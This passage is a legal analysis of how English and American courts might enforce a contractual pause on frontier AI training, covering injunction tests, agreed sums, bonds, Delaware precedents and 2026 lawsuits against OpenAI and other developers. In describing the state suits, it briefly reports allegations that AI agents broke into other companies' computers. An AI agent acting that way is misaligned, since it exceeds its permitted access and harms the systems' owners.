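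The In-House Lawyer points out that "clear" sets a high standard, since both courts had dismissed as fanciful Fallon's defence that Araci told him to ride in the French Derby the next day instead. A developer that secretly trained at five times the threshold would have little better defence than Fallon's, but one with a reasonable argument about whether reinforcement learning counts towards the limit would be entitled to the full test.

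#### Interim orders that decide the case

Lord Diplock, who devised the American Cyanamid test, qualified it in NWL v Woods (1979), where a shipowner wanted to stop union officials from organising a boycott of its vessel. The test assumes that a trial will follow. If the interim decision would leave the losing side with no reason to go to trial, the judge should also weigh how likely the claimant is to win there. The Derby was an obvious example, because Araci could not have the race rerun after a trial.

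In Lansing Linde v Kerr (1991), the Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to a former employee's 12-month promise not to compete, which would have mostly expired before any trial. Myerson, a law firm, describes a more recent case about a maintenance contractor in which the judge also had to consider the actual prospects of success.

If a twelve-month pause covenant would not come to trial for nine months, an interim order would give the holder three-quarters of what it bargained for without a trial. Refusing the order could be just as final, because the developer might finish the model in a few weeks. The judge would therefore have to consider the merits before deciding whether to grant the order. That suits a charity or an investor with a precise contract and good evidence. A rival would have to persuade the judge, at a hearing that might last only a day, that its covenant probably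 complies with competition law.

### Whether the agreed sum makes an order unnecessary

The developer could argue that the parties already priced a breach at $5 billion, so the holder should take the money. The Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in Bath v Mowlem (2004). Mowlem was restoring Bath's spa for the council and would not let another contractor in to repair the peeling paint in the pools. The contract fixed a sum for delay, but the council stood to lose more than that. Lord Justice Mance said that the sum was not "an agreed price to permit" Mowlem to break its contract, and the court upheld an injunction.

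In AB v CD (2014), the Court of Appeal extended this reasoning to a contract that limited damages. Fenwick Elliott's *Injunctions, limitation of liability clauses and the meaning of "adequate remedy"* describes the dispute. AB's only income came from its licence to use an online marketplace. CD announced that it would end the licence on 31 December 2013. The contract capped damages and excluded lost profits, so AB could recover little even if CD was in the wrong. The first judge refused an injunction because AB had agreed to those limits, though he admitted a "nagging doubt".

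The Court of Appeal granted the injunction. Lord Justice Underhill reasoned that a clause limiting damages restricts what the parties can recover after a breach, but does not permit either of them to commit one. Lord Justice Laws thought that such a limit favours an injunction. The claimant must still show a substantial risk of a loss that the clause would stop it from recovering. The decision may make it harder for a company to walk away from a contract by paying damages, according to CMS Law-Now's *Energy sector consequential loss clause may impact on injunctive relief* (2014).

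The two cases differ from the example covenant because in both, the contract offered the claimant less than its probable loss. In the example, the rival would lose $1 billion and receive $5 billion. The developer could argue that $5 billion is more than adequate, and The In-House Lawyer suggested in 2011 that a well-drafted clause covering the actual breach might persuade a judge to refuse an injunction. AB v CD makes a refusal less likely, and the example covenant expressly says that the holder may "also" seek an injunction. But a judge is not bound by that wording and could still find $5 billion a sufficient remedy for a purely commercial loss.

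If the developer relies on the $5 billion to avoid an injunction, it can hardly argue later that the sum is an unenforceable penalty. But if it argues that from the outset, the charity is left with nominal damages and has a very strong reason to ask for an injunction.

The holder may also have to choose between an injunction and the agreed sum. In General Accident v Noel (1902), the judge held that an insurance company could not have both for breach of the same covenant. The holder would normally choose at trial, so an interim order should not prevent it from claiming the $5 billion later. A monthly charge for training would reduce the conflict, because the holder could collect it for the months before the order and still stop the run for the rest of the year.

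### The undertaking in damages

A judge who grants an interim injunction almost always requires the applicant to give an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to the court to compensate the other side if it later turns out that the order should not have been made. For a frontier developer, the amount could be enormous.

Suppose a halt costs the developer $20 million a day in idle chips, staff and delay. This is about a tenth of the $192 million a day that Anthropic's one-year infrastructure bill works out at. A halt of six weeks would then cost

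42 days × $20 million = $840 million.

Six weeks is realistic if the court arranges a quick trial. In Priyanka, a judge ordered one on 14 August 2019 and it took place 41 days later. If the delay also cost the developer $500 million in sales, the total would be $1.34 billion. The developer would have to prove these losses and could not claim for chips it had used for other work.

#### The investor and the rival

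The fund with $500 billion could afford $840 million, but that is more than three times the $250 million it paid for the covenant. If it had an 80% chance of winning at trial, the expected cost of the undertaking would be $168 million. The fund might accept that cost to prevent a serious accident, though its own investors could reasonably ask why they should bear it. A large rival could also pay, and would be risking less than the $1 billion it expected to lose from the run.

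A judge may ask for security if the applicant has few assets. In *TTSJV W.L.L. & Ors v BapCo Refining B.S.C. (Closed)* (Pepperall, 2026), a joint venture upgrading an oil refinery in Bahrain wanted to stop the owner from collecting $484 million under a bank guarantee. The joint venture's parent companies joined the claim to back its undertaking. The judge refused the injunction for other reasons. A fund that held the covenant through a shell company would probably need the same kind of support.

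#### The charity

A charity with $50 million in the bank could cover two and a half days. Its trustees would also have to consider whether they could properly risk everything it owned on one application.

A claimant's lack of money does not always prevent an injunction. 33 Bedford Row's *Commercial Injunction* quotes Lord Denning's remark in Allen v Jambo Holdings (1979) that a poor claimant should not be refused an order just because he is poor. It also cites a Privy Council appeal in which conservation groups tried to halt a dam in Belize. The Privy Council accepted that a court can dispense with an undertaking in damages, but it did not stop the dam.

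In 1995 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds asked the House of Lords for an interim order to protect Lappel Bank, a mudflat in Kent, from a port's expansion while the European Court of Justice considered whether the government had broken the law. The Lords refused, partly because the charity had not offered an undertaking to cover the losses from delay. The European court ruled in the charity's favour in 1996, but the port had already developed the mudflat. A safety charity could likewise win its trial after the developer had finished training the model.

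The charity should deal with this problem before it signs. It could buy insurance or ask wealthy donors to guarantee an undertaking. The contract could also include a clause in which the developer agrees to accept an undertaking limited to, say, $10 million. The clause would not bind the judge, but a developer that had agreed to it would find it awkward to demand more.

#### A government body

When a government asks for an injunction to enforce the law, judges usually do not require an undertaking. The House of Lords established this in Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State for Trade (1974), but it treated cases differently if the government was suing to protect its own property or contractual rights. A government body that held the example covenant would be suing on a contract, so it should expect to give the same undertaking as a private company.

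It could afford a long halt more easily than a charity, but the cost would still be politically difficult. In *Westminster City Council v Gems House Residences Chiltern Street Limited & Anor* (Hodge, 2025), the council obtained an interim injunction in October 2024 in a dispute over whether 16 flats had to be used as affordable housing. The judge dismissed its claim 265 days later. At $20 million a day, a training halt of that length would cost $5.3 billion, more than the agreed sum.

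#### Going straight to a quick trial

A holder that cannot afford the undertaking can skip the interim order and seek a final injunction at an early trial. A final injunction requires no undertaking, because the court has already decided who is right. The seller in Priyanka did this, and Edwards did not count that choice against the seller, which had protested as soon as it learned of the first voyage.

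The developer could train until the trial. A ship can make only one voyage in six weeks, but a developer with enough chips might complete a model in that time. The holder should therefore ask the developer to promise the court that it will not train before the trial. A developer that expects to win may agree in exchange for an early trial date, although it will probably also want an undertaking from the holder.

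## When an American court would order a halt: Martin Marietta v Vulcan and Twitter v Musk

English judges presume that a party should keep a clear promise not to act. American judges usually ask first whether money would be an adequate remedy, which makes an injunction harder to get. It is easier to get one in Delaware, where courts let the parties agree in the contract that money would not be adequate. In 2012 Delaware's courts stopped Martin Marietta from pursuing a takeover of Vulcan for four months, and they relied heavily on a sentence of this kind in a contract Martin Marietta had signed.

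### The takeover that had to wait

Vulcan and Martin Marietta were the two largest American producers of aggregates, the stone and similar materials used in roads and buildings. In 2010 their chief executives began discussing a merger. Ward Nye, who ran Martin Marietta, worried that a leak could expose his company to a hostile bid, an attempt to buy it without its board's agreement. His general counsel therefore drafted a strict confidentiality agreement. It allowed each company to use the other's private information only to evaluate a merger between the two. A second agreement covered the information their antitrust lawyers exchanged.

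After learning more at a meeting in March 2011, Martin Marietta raised its estimate of the annual savings from a merger by as much as $100 million. The talks soon failed, and Martin Marietta used what it had learned to plan a hostile bid. On 12 December 2011 it offered Vulcan's shareholders half a Martin Marietta share for each of theirs, and in January it proposed four new directors for Vulcan's board. Its public filings disclosed details of the negotiations and the expected savings.

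The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on 4 May 2012, 144 days after the bid began, that Martin Marietta had broken both agreements. It barred the company for four months from pursuing its share offer, contesting the board seats or taking any other step towards control of Vulcan. The state's Supreme Court heard the appeal and upheld the order on 31 May. Vulcan's annual meeting was due on 1 June, so in practice Martin Marietta had to wait until 2013 to contest the seats.

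Justice Jacobs gave the Supreme Court's reasons in July 2012, in *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company*. The companies had agreed that money damages would not be a sufficient remedy for any breach, and that the innocent party "shall be entitled to equitable relief". He held that such a statement is enough by itself to establish irreparable harm, which is harm that a later award of money could not adequately repair. He added that the trial judge had also found actual harm, since Vulcan had lost bargaining power and its executives had been distracted during an industry recession.

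Martin Marietta argued that the injunction would hurt investors by depriving Vulcan's shareholders of an attractive offer. The trial judge, Chancellor Leo Strine, thought investors would lose more if companies could not rely on confidentiality agreements, because many merger talks would then never begin. He also noted that Martin Marietta had itself insisted on the terms it was now trying to escape, and wrote that a company should not make a promise it is unwilling to honour.

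#### What the order shows about a halt

The case is a close precedent for a pause covenant because the judge enforced a contract with a competitor by barring a big company, for a fixed period, from carrying out its main strategic plan. Neither agreement expressly banned hostile bids, but the judge still halted this one because Martin Marietta had built it on information it had no right to use, and an order against further disclosure would have come too late. A covenant holder could argue by analogy that a judge should stop a developer from releasing a model trained in breach of the covenant. The argument would be easier if the covenant expressly prohibited release, which the example covenant does not.

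The four-month order is also helpful because it ran after the main confidentiality agreement had expired on 3 May 2012, the day before the ruling. Strine treated the four months as a replacement for the period of peace that Vulcan had lost between the start of the bid and the expiry date. If a developer trained secretly for the last four months of its pause, a holder could ask for a four-month halt afterwards. The holder could not count on getting one, because the second agreement in Vulcan's case had no expiry date, and Strine mentioned this as a reason why even a longer order might have been justified. The covenant should therefore state that any period of forbidden training extends the pause by the same amount.

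Martin Marietta's bid was still unfinished when the trial ended, so the court could still stop it. But a developer with enough chips might complete a model in 144 days, before a court could halt the training.

### Twitter and the $1 billion fee

The confidentiality agreements in Martin Marietta set no agreed sum, whereas the contract in Twitter v Musk provided for both a large fee and a right to specific performance. On 25 April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. He then complained publicly about the number of fake accounts on the service, and on 8 July his lawyers sent a letter purporting to end the agreement. Twitter sued four days later in the Court of Chancery, asking it to order him to complete the purchase.

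Twitter set out the agreement's remedies in its proxy statement, the document it sent to shareholders before they voted on the deal. Musk's acquisition company would owe Twitter $1 billion if Twitter terminated the agreement because of a breach on his side. It is easy to mistake this fee for the price of walking away, but it fell due only if Twitter chose to terminate. Twitter could instead keep the agreement alive and ask a court to enforce it. To make Musk put up his own money and close the deal, it had to meet three conditions:

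- The ordinary conditions for closing were satisfied or waived, and the buyer had failed to close on time.
- The lenders had provided their loans, or would do so at closing.
- Twitter confirmed that it would complete the deal if the money arrived.

Twitter could not have both the order and the fee. Damages would have been a poor substitute for the order, because the agreement capped them at $1 billion, or about $1.30 a share, even for a deliberate breach.

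#### From filing to closing

Both sides wanted a faster case than usual but disagreed about how fast. According to Reorg (2022), Twitter asked for a four-day trial in late September and Musk for a ten-day trial in mid-February 2023. His lawyers objected to rushing a $44 billion case to trial in two months, in a written opposition included in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter vs. Musk* (2022). Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the court, heard the arguments on 19 July, a week after Twitter sued. She said that "delay threatens irreparable harm", according to Fortune's *Twitter wins its bid for an expedited trial* (2022), and ordered a five-day trial in October.

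The trial was due to start on 17 October (Fox Business, *Musk-Twitter Oct. 17 trial halted by judge*), 97 days after Twitter sued. Early that month, Musk said he would go ahead with the purchase. Twitter opposed suspending the case because his promise did not ensure a quick closing. McCormick (2022), in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, gave him until 5pm on 28 October to close the deal and told the parties to email her that evening for a November trial date if it had not closed. Musk completed the purchase on 27 October, 107 days after Twitter sued.

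McCormick never decided whether Musk had broken the agreement or whether she would order him to perform it, so the case is not a precedent on either point. But Musk had good reason to take the possibility of such an order seriously. In Snow Phipps v KCake (2021), McCormick had ordered a private equity firm to complete its $550 million purchase of a supplier of cake decorations. The firm's loans had not come through, but she held that it could not rely on that failure because it had contributed to it. Delaware Lawyer (2022) cautioned that Delaware's Supreme Court had never affirmed any of the decisions ordering specific performance of this kind of deal.

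#### Terms worth copying

Twitter's agreement let the innocent party choose between the fee and performance. Under the example covenant, the $5 billion falls due as soon as the developer starts a forbidden run, whatever the holder wants. The developer therefore has a slightly better argument than Musk had that payment was meant to take the place of performance. A holder that cares mainly about the pause could remove this argument by making the sum payable only if the holder chooses to end the covenant.

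The merger agreement also had an end date of 24 October 2022, but a suit to enforce the agreement would extend that date until 20 business days after the litigation ended, or for whatever period the court set. Without such a term, a defendant can benefit from every month of delay. A 12-month pause is especially vulnerable because a developer could use up much of it on procedural arguments.

An order to complete a purchase requires one act on one day, and the court can easily tell whether the defendant has done it. An order to halt training lasts longer but only requires the developer not to train. Neither resembles an order to keep a supermarket trading for years, which the House of Lords refused to make against Argyll.

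### The general American rules

Under section 359 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, reprinted by Open Casebook, a court will not order specific performance or an injunction if damages would adequately protect what the injured party expected from the contract. Section 360 lists what makes damages inadequate: the loss is hard to prove with reasonable certainty, money could not buy a suitable substitute, or the claimant probably could not collect an award. The lack of a substitute will often be the best argument for a claimant trying to enforce a pause, because nobody else can sell it a pause by the same developer.

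Section 361 allows a court to order compliance even if the contract sets a sum to be paid on breach, and the larger states take the same view. Section 3389 of California's Civil Code allows specific performance of a contract otherwise suited to it, even if the party in default is willing to pay the liquidated damages. In Rubinstein v Rubinstein (1968), New York's Court of Appeals held that a liquidated damages clause does not prevent specific performance unless the contract makes the money the only remedy. The example covenant does not make it the only remedy.

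Under section 366, a court should refuse an order if the burden of supervising it would be out of proportion to the benefit. The precise threshold and inspection arrangements that would help a holder in England would also overcome this objection.

#### eBay and final injunctions

Federal courts have their own test for a final injunction, from eBay v MercExchange (2006). MercExchange owned a patent on a method of selling goods online and licensed its patents to others. A jury found that eBay had infringed the patent, and the federal appeals court for patent cases held that an injunction should follow almost automatically. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A claimant has to show that:

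1. it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. remedies such as damages are inadequate to compensate for it;
3. an injunction is justified in view of the hardship to each side; and
4. an injunction would not disserve the public interest.

The Court also rejected the trial judge's suggestion that a patent owner would not suffer irreparable harm if it was willing to sell licences and did not use the invention itself. A university researcher, it said, might reasonably prefer to license an invention. That reasoning helps a charity, which has no product of its own to protect. But Justice Kennedy, joined by three other justices, warned about companies that use the threat of an injunction to extract excessive fees. When the case returned to the trial judge, the judge refused the injunction again.

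The decision concerned patents, but the Court based it on traditional principles of equity, and federal judges often apply the same test to contracts. That test leaves the holder of a negative covenant worse off than in England, where the developer would have to explain why the judge should not enforce it.

#### Winter and interim orders

The leading federal case on injunctions before trial is Winter v Natural Resources Defense Council (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California because the noise could injure whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts granted a preliminary injunction, partly because they thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough when the groups had a strong case.

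The US Supreme Court requires a claimant seeking an interim order to show that it is likely to win at trial, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. This is stricter than the English interim test, which initially requires only a serious question to be tried. The federal appeals court for California has kept a more flexible version. Under Alliance for the Wild Rockies v Cottrell (2011), serious questions about the merits can be enough if the balance of hardships strongly favours the claimant, but the claimant must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the order is in the public interest.

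Delaware's test for an interim order is similar. A ruling published by Delaware Courts concerned a dispute over storage tanks, in which a company called GT had blocked the road that Buckeye's customers used, to make Buckeye pay a disputed fee. The judge found that Buckeye had a reasonable probability of success and faced a threat of irreparable harm, and ordered GT to let the customers through until trial. A developer might try a similar tactic by starting training and then offering to negotiate.

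### How much an irreparable-harm clause is worth

The example covenant does not include a statement that a breach would cause irreparable harm, and in Delaware it should. The Court of Chancery has treated such statements as sufficient to establish that harm in a series of cases going back to the 1990s, and Jacobs quoted the rule with approval. The wording should follow Vulcan's contract and entitle the holder to an injunction, since a clause that the holder "may seek" an injunction adds little to its existing right to ask for one.

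Even Delaware judges keep some discretion to refuse such orders. In AM General v Renco (2012), the Court of Chancery said it need not ignore facts that plainly show no irreparable harm. In 26 Capital v Tiger Resort (2023), it refused to make the owner of a Manila casino complete a merger, although the contract provided for specific performance. An adviser to the owner had been secretly working with the company that wanted the order, and the judge doubted he could make people in the Philippines obey it. Similar problems could arise with a pause if the rival seeking the order had secretly trained its own model, or if the developer was using a data centre abroad.

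Other courts give these clauses much less weight. In Dominion Video v EchoStar (2004), a Christian satellite broadcaster had an exclusivity agreement with EchoStar, which ran the Dish Network. When EchoStar started carrying other Christian channels, the trial judge ordered it to stop, relying on the exclusivity promise and the contract's statement that a breach would cause irreparable harm. The federal appeals court in Denver reversed, holding that neither was enough without evidence of harm that money could not repair, such as a loss of goodwill or market position that nobody could calculate.

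New York lies somewhere between the two. In Ticor Title v Cohen (1999), the federal appeals court there upheld an injunction that kept a title insurance salesman from working for a competitor for six months. It said a similar clause in his contract might arguably count as an admission, but it also relied on his unusually close relationships with clients.

The choice of court may therefore matter more than the choice of law. A federal judge usually applies federal standards to an interim injunction even if Delaware law governs the contract, so a holder that chose only Delaware law could still have to argue about Dominion. Twitter's agreement avoided this by sending disputes to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury and regularly hears urgent corporate cases. A pause covenant should also name that court, but the holder would need to seek an injunction and not only money, because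 the court mainly hears equitable claims.

### The rival, the investor and the charity

#### A calculation that helps the sum and hurts the injunction

The rival would have difficulty defending the agreed sum and the injunction at the same time. The developer could use the loss calculation that supports the $5 billion to argue that the loss is measurable and that money is an adequate remedy.

The rival can answer that the two rules are consistent. American courts are more willing to enforce an agreed sum when the loss is hard to prove, and that difficulty is also a reason to grant an injunction. The parties should therefore state that the calculation leaves out losses nobody can price, such as researchers who leave for the company with the better model. Twitter's merger agreement similarly described the fee that Twitter itself might owe as reasonable compensation for a loss that would be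 impossible to calculate precisely, while still entitling both sides to specific performance.

A rival would have a good chance of an injunction in Delaware if its covenant survived antitrust law and contained the right clause. In a federal court it would need evidence that customers were likely to leave and unlikely to return. Dominion does not require the loss to be ruinous, but a rival whose expert confidently put the loss at $1 billion would struggle to show that damages were inadequate.

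#### The investor's willingness to sell

The fund would not get the safety it wanted from a refund of its $250 million, and it cannot buy protection against this developer's model from anyone else. In Delaware, a clause stating that a breach would cause irreparable harm would probably be enough to establish that harm.

A federal judge might see the fund as the kind of claimant Kennedy worried about, one that wants an injunction mainly to raise the price of a settlement. After eBay, the fund's offer to release the developer for $3 billion should not automatically defeat its claim, but it would weaken its arguments on both irreparable harm and hardship.

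#### The charity and the loss of the pause

Unlike the rival, the charity can readily show that damages are inadequate, but it has trouble identifying a harm to itself. If it relied on the danger of a catastrophe, the requirement in Winter that harm be likely would be a serious obstacle. The risk might be one in ten thousand, which a judge could hardly call likely, however terrible the outcome.

The charity should therefore argue that its injury is the loss of the pause, which is certain and irreversible once the developer trains. The argument fits well with Martin Marietta, where the court protected a period in which Vulcan would be free from a bid. It is less secure under Dominion, where losing the benefit of an exclusive arrangement was not enough.

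A federal court might not hear the charity's case, because the Constitution requires a claimant there to have suffered a concrete injury. In Dinerstein v Google (2023), a patient claimed that a hospital had broken its contract with him by sharing his anonymised medical records with Google for AI research. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that a breach of contract alone did not give him standing to sue. Other federal courts have been more willing to treat a breach as an injury in itself. A charity that had provided $50 million of auditing in return for the pause could cite the lost value as its injury. It would still be safer in a state court, where the federal rule does not apply.

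A member of the public could not sue to enforce the charity's covenant. In *Luigi Crispo v. Elon R. Musk*, McCormick (2022) dismissed a Twitter shareholder's claim for specific performance of the merger. Under Delaware law, only the parties and intended beneficiaries can enforce a contract, and the merger agreement denied shareholders the right to seek specific performance. To count as an intended beneficiary, a claimant must show that the parties meant to benefit it, either as a gift or to meet an existing obligation, and that this was a material part of their purpose.

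In the same decision, McCormick discussed Dolan v Altice (2019), in which the founders of a cable company agreed to its sale only after the buyer promised to run its local news business under an existing plan for at least five years. The founders were not parties to the merger agreement, but the court let their claim go ahead, and nobody else could enforce the promise. A charity could likewise help negotiate a pause covenant between a developer and an investor, and have the contract name it as a beneficiary with its own right to an injunction. If the investor later lost interest, the charity could still enforce the pause.

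A further ruling in Crispo's case, in October 2023, is less encouraging for the charity's money claim. McCormick said that a company could not collect the premium its shareholders lost on a failed merger, because the company itself had no right to the premium, and that a clause awarding it would be a penalty. Delaware's legislature changed the law the following year, but only for merger agreements. A charity that tried to justify $5 billion by the harm to the public would face the same objection, which gives it another reason to concentrate on the injunction.

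### The public interest

In National Society of Professional Engineers, the Supreme Court refused to let competitors defend a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous. Under the public interest factor, the holder can still argue that the public would be safer if the developer kept the covenant, but only after a judge has decided that the covenant is lawful under antitrust law.

The holder would argue that frontier training imposes a risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it, and that reducing this risk justifies a short delay. The developer can still train the model a year later, while a disaster might be permanent. The public also has an interest in companies keeping their promises, which Strine considered very important. At a final trial under eBay, the holder must prove only that an injunction would not disserve the public interest, not that the pause benefits the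 public.

The developer would reply that the halt itself could do lasting damage. If foreign laboratories kept training, the United States might lose its technological lead, and with it an advantage in defence and cybersecurity. Patients might wait longer for medicines that a better model could help discover, and customers would have fewer products to choose from. A pause by one company might also let a less careful competitor take the lead, in which case the order would make the public less safe.

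Winter shows how strong the national security argument can be. The Supreme Court accepted that the environmental groups had serious interests, but held that even if they had shown likely irreparable harm, the Navy's need to train its crews to find enemy submarines plainly outweighed it. The justices relied on detailed evidence from senior officers. A private developer would not automatically receive the same deference, but the federal government can file a statement of its interests in any American lawsuit. If the Defense Department told the court that it needed the model, a holder would probably lose an application for an interim order. If the government said nothing, the developer's warnings about foreign competition would carry much less weight, particularly if the developer had known about that competition when it signed.

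Both sides would call distinguished experts who disagreed about the size of the risk. A judge would be reluctant to choose between their forecasts and might well treat the public interest as evenly balanced. That would help the holder of a clear contract, because the developer accepted the burden of a pause in advance. A rival enforcing a covenant would benefit less, because its covenant also raises the question of whether the public is losing competition. A judge could also narrow the order, for example by letting the developer fix security flaws in its existing models or complete a specific defence project.

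### Security for an interim order

Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may grant an interim order only if the applicant gives security in an amount the judge considers proper. The security, usually a bond from an insurance company, covers the other side's costs and losses if the judge should not have granted the order.

Two technology disputes show how large these bonds can be. In 2012 a federal judge in California required Apple to post a $95.6 million bond before an injunction against sales of Samsung's Galaxy Nexus phone could take effect. In Nintendo v Galoob (1994), an injunction had stopped Galoob, a toy company, from selling its Game Genie, a device that altered Nintendo games, for about a year. Galoob then won at trial, and the appeals court upheld an award to it of the whole $15 million bond.

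A halt to frontier training could cost far more. At the $20 million a day assumed earlier, a halt that lasted the 97 days between Twitter's claim and its trial date would cost $1.94 billion. If an insurer charged 1% a year for a bond of that size, the premium would be about $19 million. The fund and the rival could pay that premium, but a charity with $50 million would struggle, because the insurer would also want assets to secure the rest of the bond.

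The American system nevertheless has a major advantage for the charity. In England, an undertaking in damages is normally unlimited, so a claimant may not know how much it has risked until it loses. In federal court, a party that obtained a wrongly granted order in good faith generally owes no more than the bond. The US Supreme Court said in W. R. Grace v Local Union 759 (1983) that without a bond there is no claim for damages from a mistaken injunction, and Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a similar limit in Guzzetta v Service Corporation of Westover Hills (2010). The charity would learn the maximum cost before the order took effect and could withdraw if it was too high.

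The developer has a corresponding reason to ask for a large bond at the outset. Judges sometimes accept a small one from a group acting in the public interest. In Natural Resources Defense Council v Morton (1971), a group stopped the federal government from selling offshore oil leases after posting only $100. In Save Our Sonoran v Flowers (2005), the bond for halting a housing development in the Arizona desert was $50,000. But these groups were enforcing environmental statutes, and a judge may be less lenient with a charity suing on a private contract. A clause limiting the bond to $10 million, like the one suggested for an English undertaking, would be good evidence of what the parties considered a fair way to divide the risk.

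Rule 65(c) exempts the United States and its agencies from giving security. The exemption applies whether the government is enforcing a law or its own contract, unlike the English practice for public bodies. A federal agency that held the covenant could therefore ask for a halt without putting up money. The rule does not apply to final injunctions, so Vulcan needed no bond for its four-month injunction, and a private holder that cannot afford security could ask for an early trial, as in England.

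## How fast a court could stop a training run: Florida v OpenAI and other suits against AI companies

If a holder goes straight to an early trial, the developer may finish the model before the trial starts. Recent suits involving AI companies give some idea of how long courts take. None of them was brought to enforce a pause covenant, but in one a state has asked a judge to stop a frontier developer from building new models.

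### Florida v OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed in the state court for Highlands County, also names five OpenAI companies. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, based on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida asked for an injunction, damages, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

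OpenAI moved the case to federal court. A defendant can do this if the claim depends on federal law, and the complaint referred to the federal statute on children's online privacy. On 10 July Florida asked for the case to go back, because it was suing only under state law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). It called the move an attempt to delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). The federal judge decided that she had no jurisdiction and returned the case to state court, Mealey's reported on 10 September (*Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

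By then, 101 days had passed since Florida sued, and the two sides had spent much of that time arguing over which court should hear the case. Florida was partly responsible for the delay because it did not ask for an interim order until 28 September.

#### The motion to stop new models

In its September motion, Florida asked the Highlands County court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safeguards. It also asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, and restrict features that make it seem human or prolong conversations (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). A judge could grant some of these other requests and still refuse to halt development.

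Florida relied heavily on OpenAI's own statements. Its lawyers wrote that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". According to a report reproduced in *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (BeauHD, 2026), they also quoted Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board that month. Christiano saw a meaningful risk that rapid progress would lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Claimants can rarely prove the danger of irreparable harm by quoting one of the defendant's directors.

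But a company can support a slowdown in public without consenting to a court order. OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for the entire industry and "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). A developer that had signed a pause covenant could make the same complaint, but it would have accepted the unequal burden by signing.

The motion was still pending 46 days later, on 13 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

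#### The pause that ended first

OpenAI had already stopped training its most capable models when Florida filed the motion. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. It began eight days before the motion and ended three days after it, without any ruling from the court.

Stopping voluntarily does not ordinarily defeat a claim for an injunction, because the defendant could start again as soon as the judge dismissed the case. But it does make the claim look less urgent. If a developer suspends a forbidden run when the holder complains, the holder should ask for a written promise not to resume without, say, 14 days' notice. A refusal would be a good reason to go to court at once.

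### The eight states and the nonprofits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states shared lawyers and that the complaints contained long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, particularly to children. They also complain about OpenAI's collection of children's data and about AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. Iowa has a separate count on how OpenAI tests such agents.

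The states are suing mostly under consumer protection laws, such as Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act and the Kansas Consumer Protection Act (Carolino, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

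That last request would be difficult to turn into an order, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. A judge could much more easily decide whether a company told parents that a product was safe. Florida's request for independent safeguards is more practical, but the judge would still have to decide who approves them and by what standard.

Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said that state attorneys general have the power to move quickly, but their case against Meta took almost three years. Dozens of states sued the company in October 2023 over harm to young users, and it settled in August 2026 for $18 billion (Levy 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). In mid-November, the eight suits against OpenAI were only a month old.

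#### A request to stop five companies

On 12 November, four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked the San Francisco Superior Court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they rely on California's unfair competition law and allege danger to public health and interference with computer systems. Eight weeks earlier, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini subscribers had sued AI companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

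These groups resemble the charity in the example covenant, except that they are real and no developer has promised them anything. They must first show that they are entitled to sue. California's statute requires a private claimant to have lost money or property, and the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the companies' models. California Medical Association v Aetna (2023) is a good precedent for them, because the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time responding to an unfair practice.

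Their argument that AI development is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, is more doubtful. In People v ConAgra (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. But in State v Johnson & Johnson (2021), Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend nuisance to the marketing of lawful products, and so overturned a $465 million judgment over opioids. Even ConAgra concerned harm that had already happened and required the companies to pay for a clean-up. Stopping a whole industry because of harm it may cause in the future would extend nuisance law much further.

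The nonprofits' suit was only three weeks old at the start of December. An order in that suit would affect far more training than enforcing one covenant would, but a judge would probably be much more reluctant to grant it.

### What a contract would add

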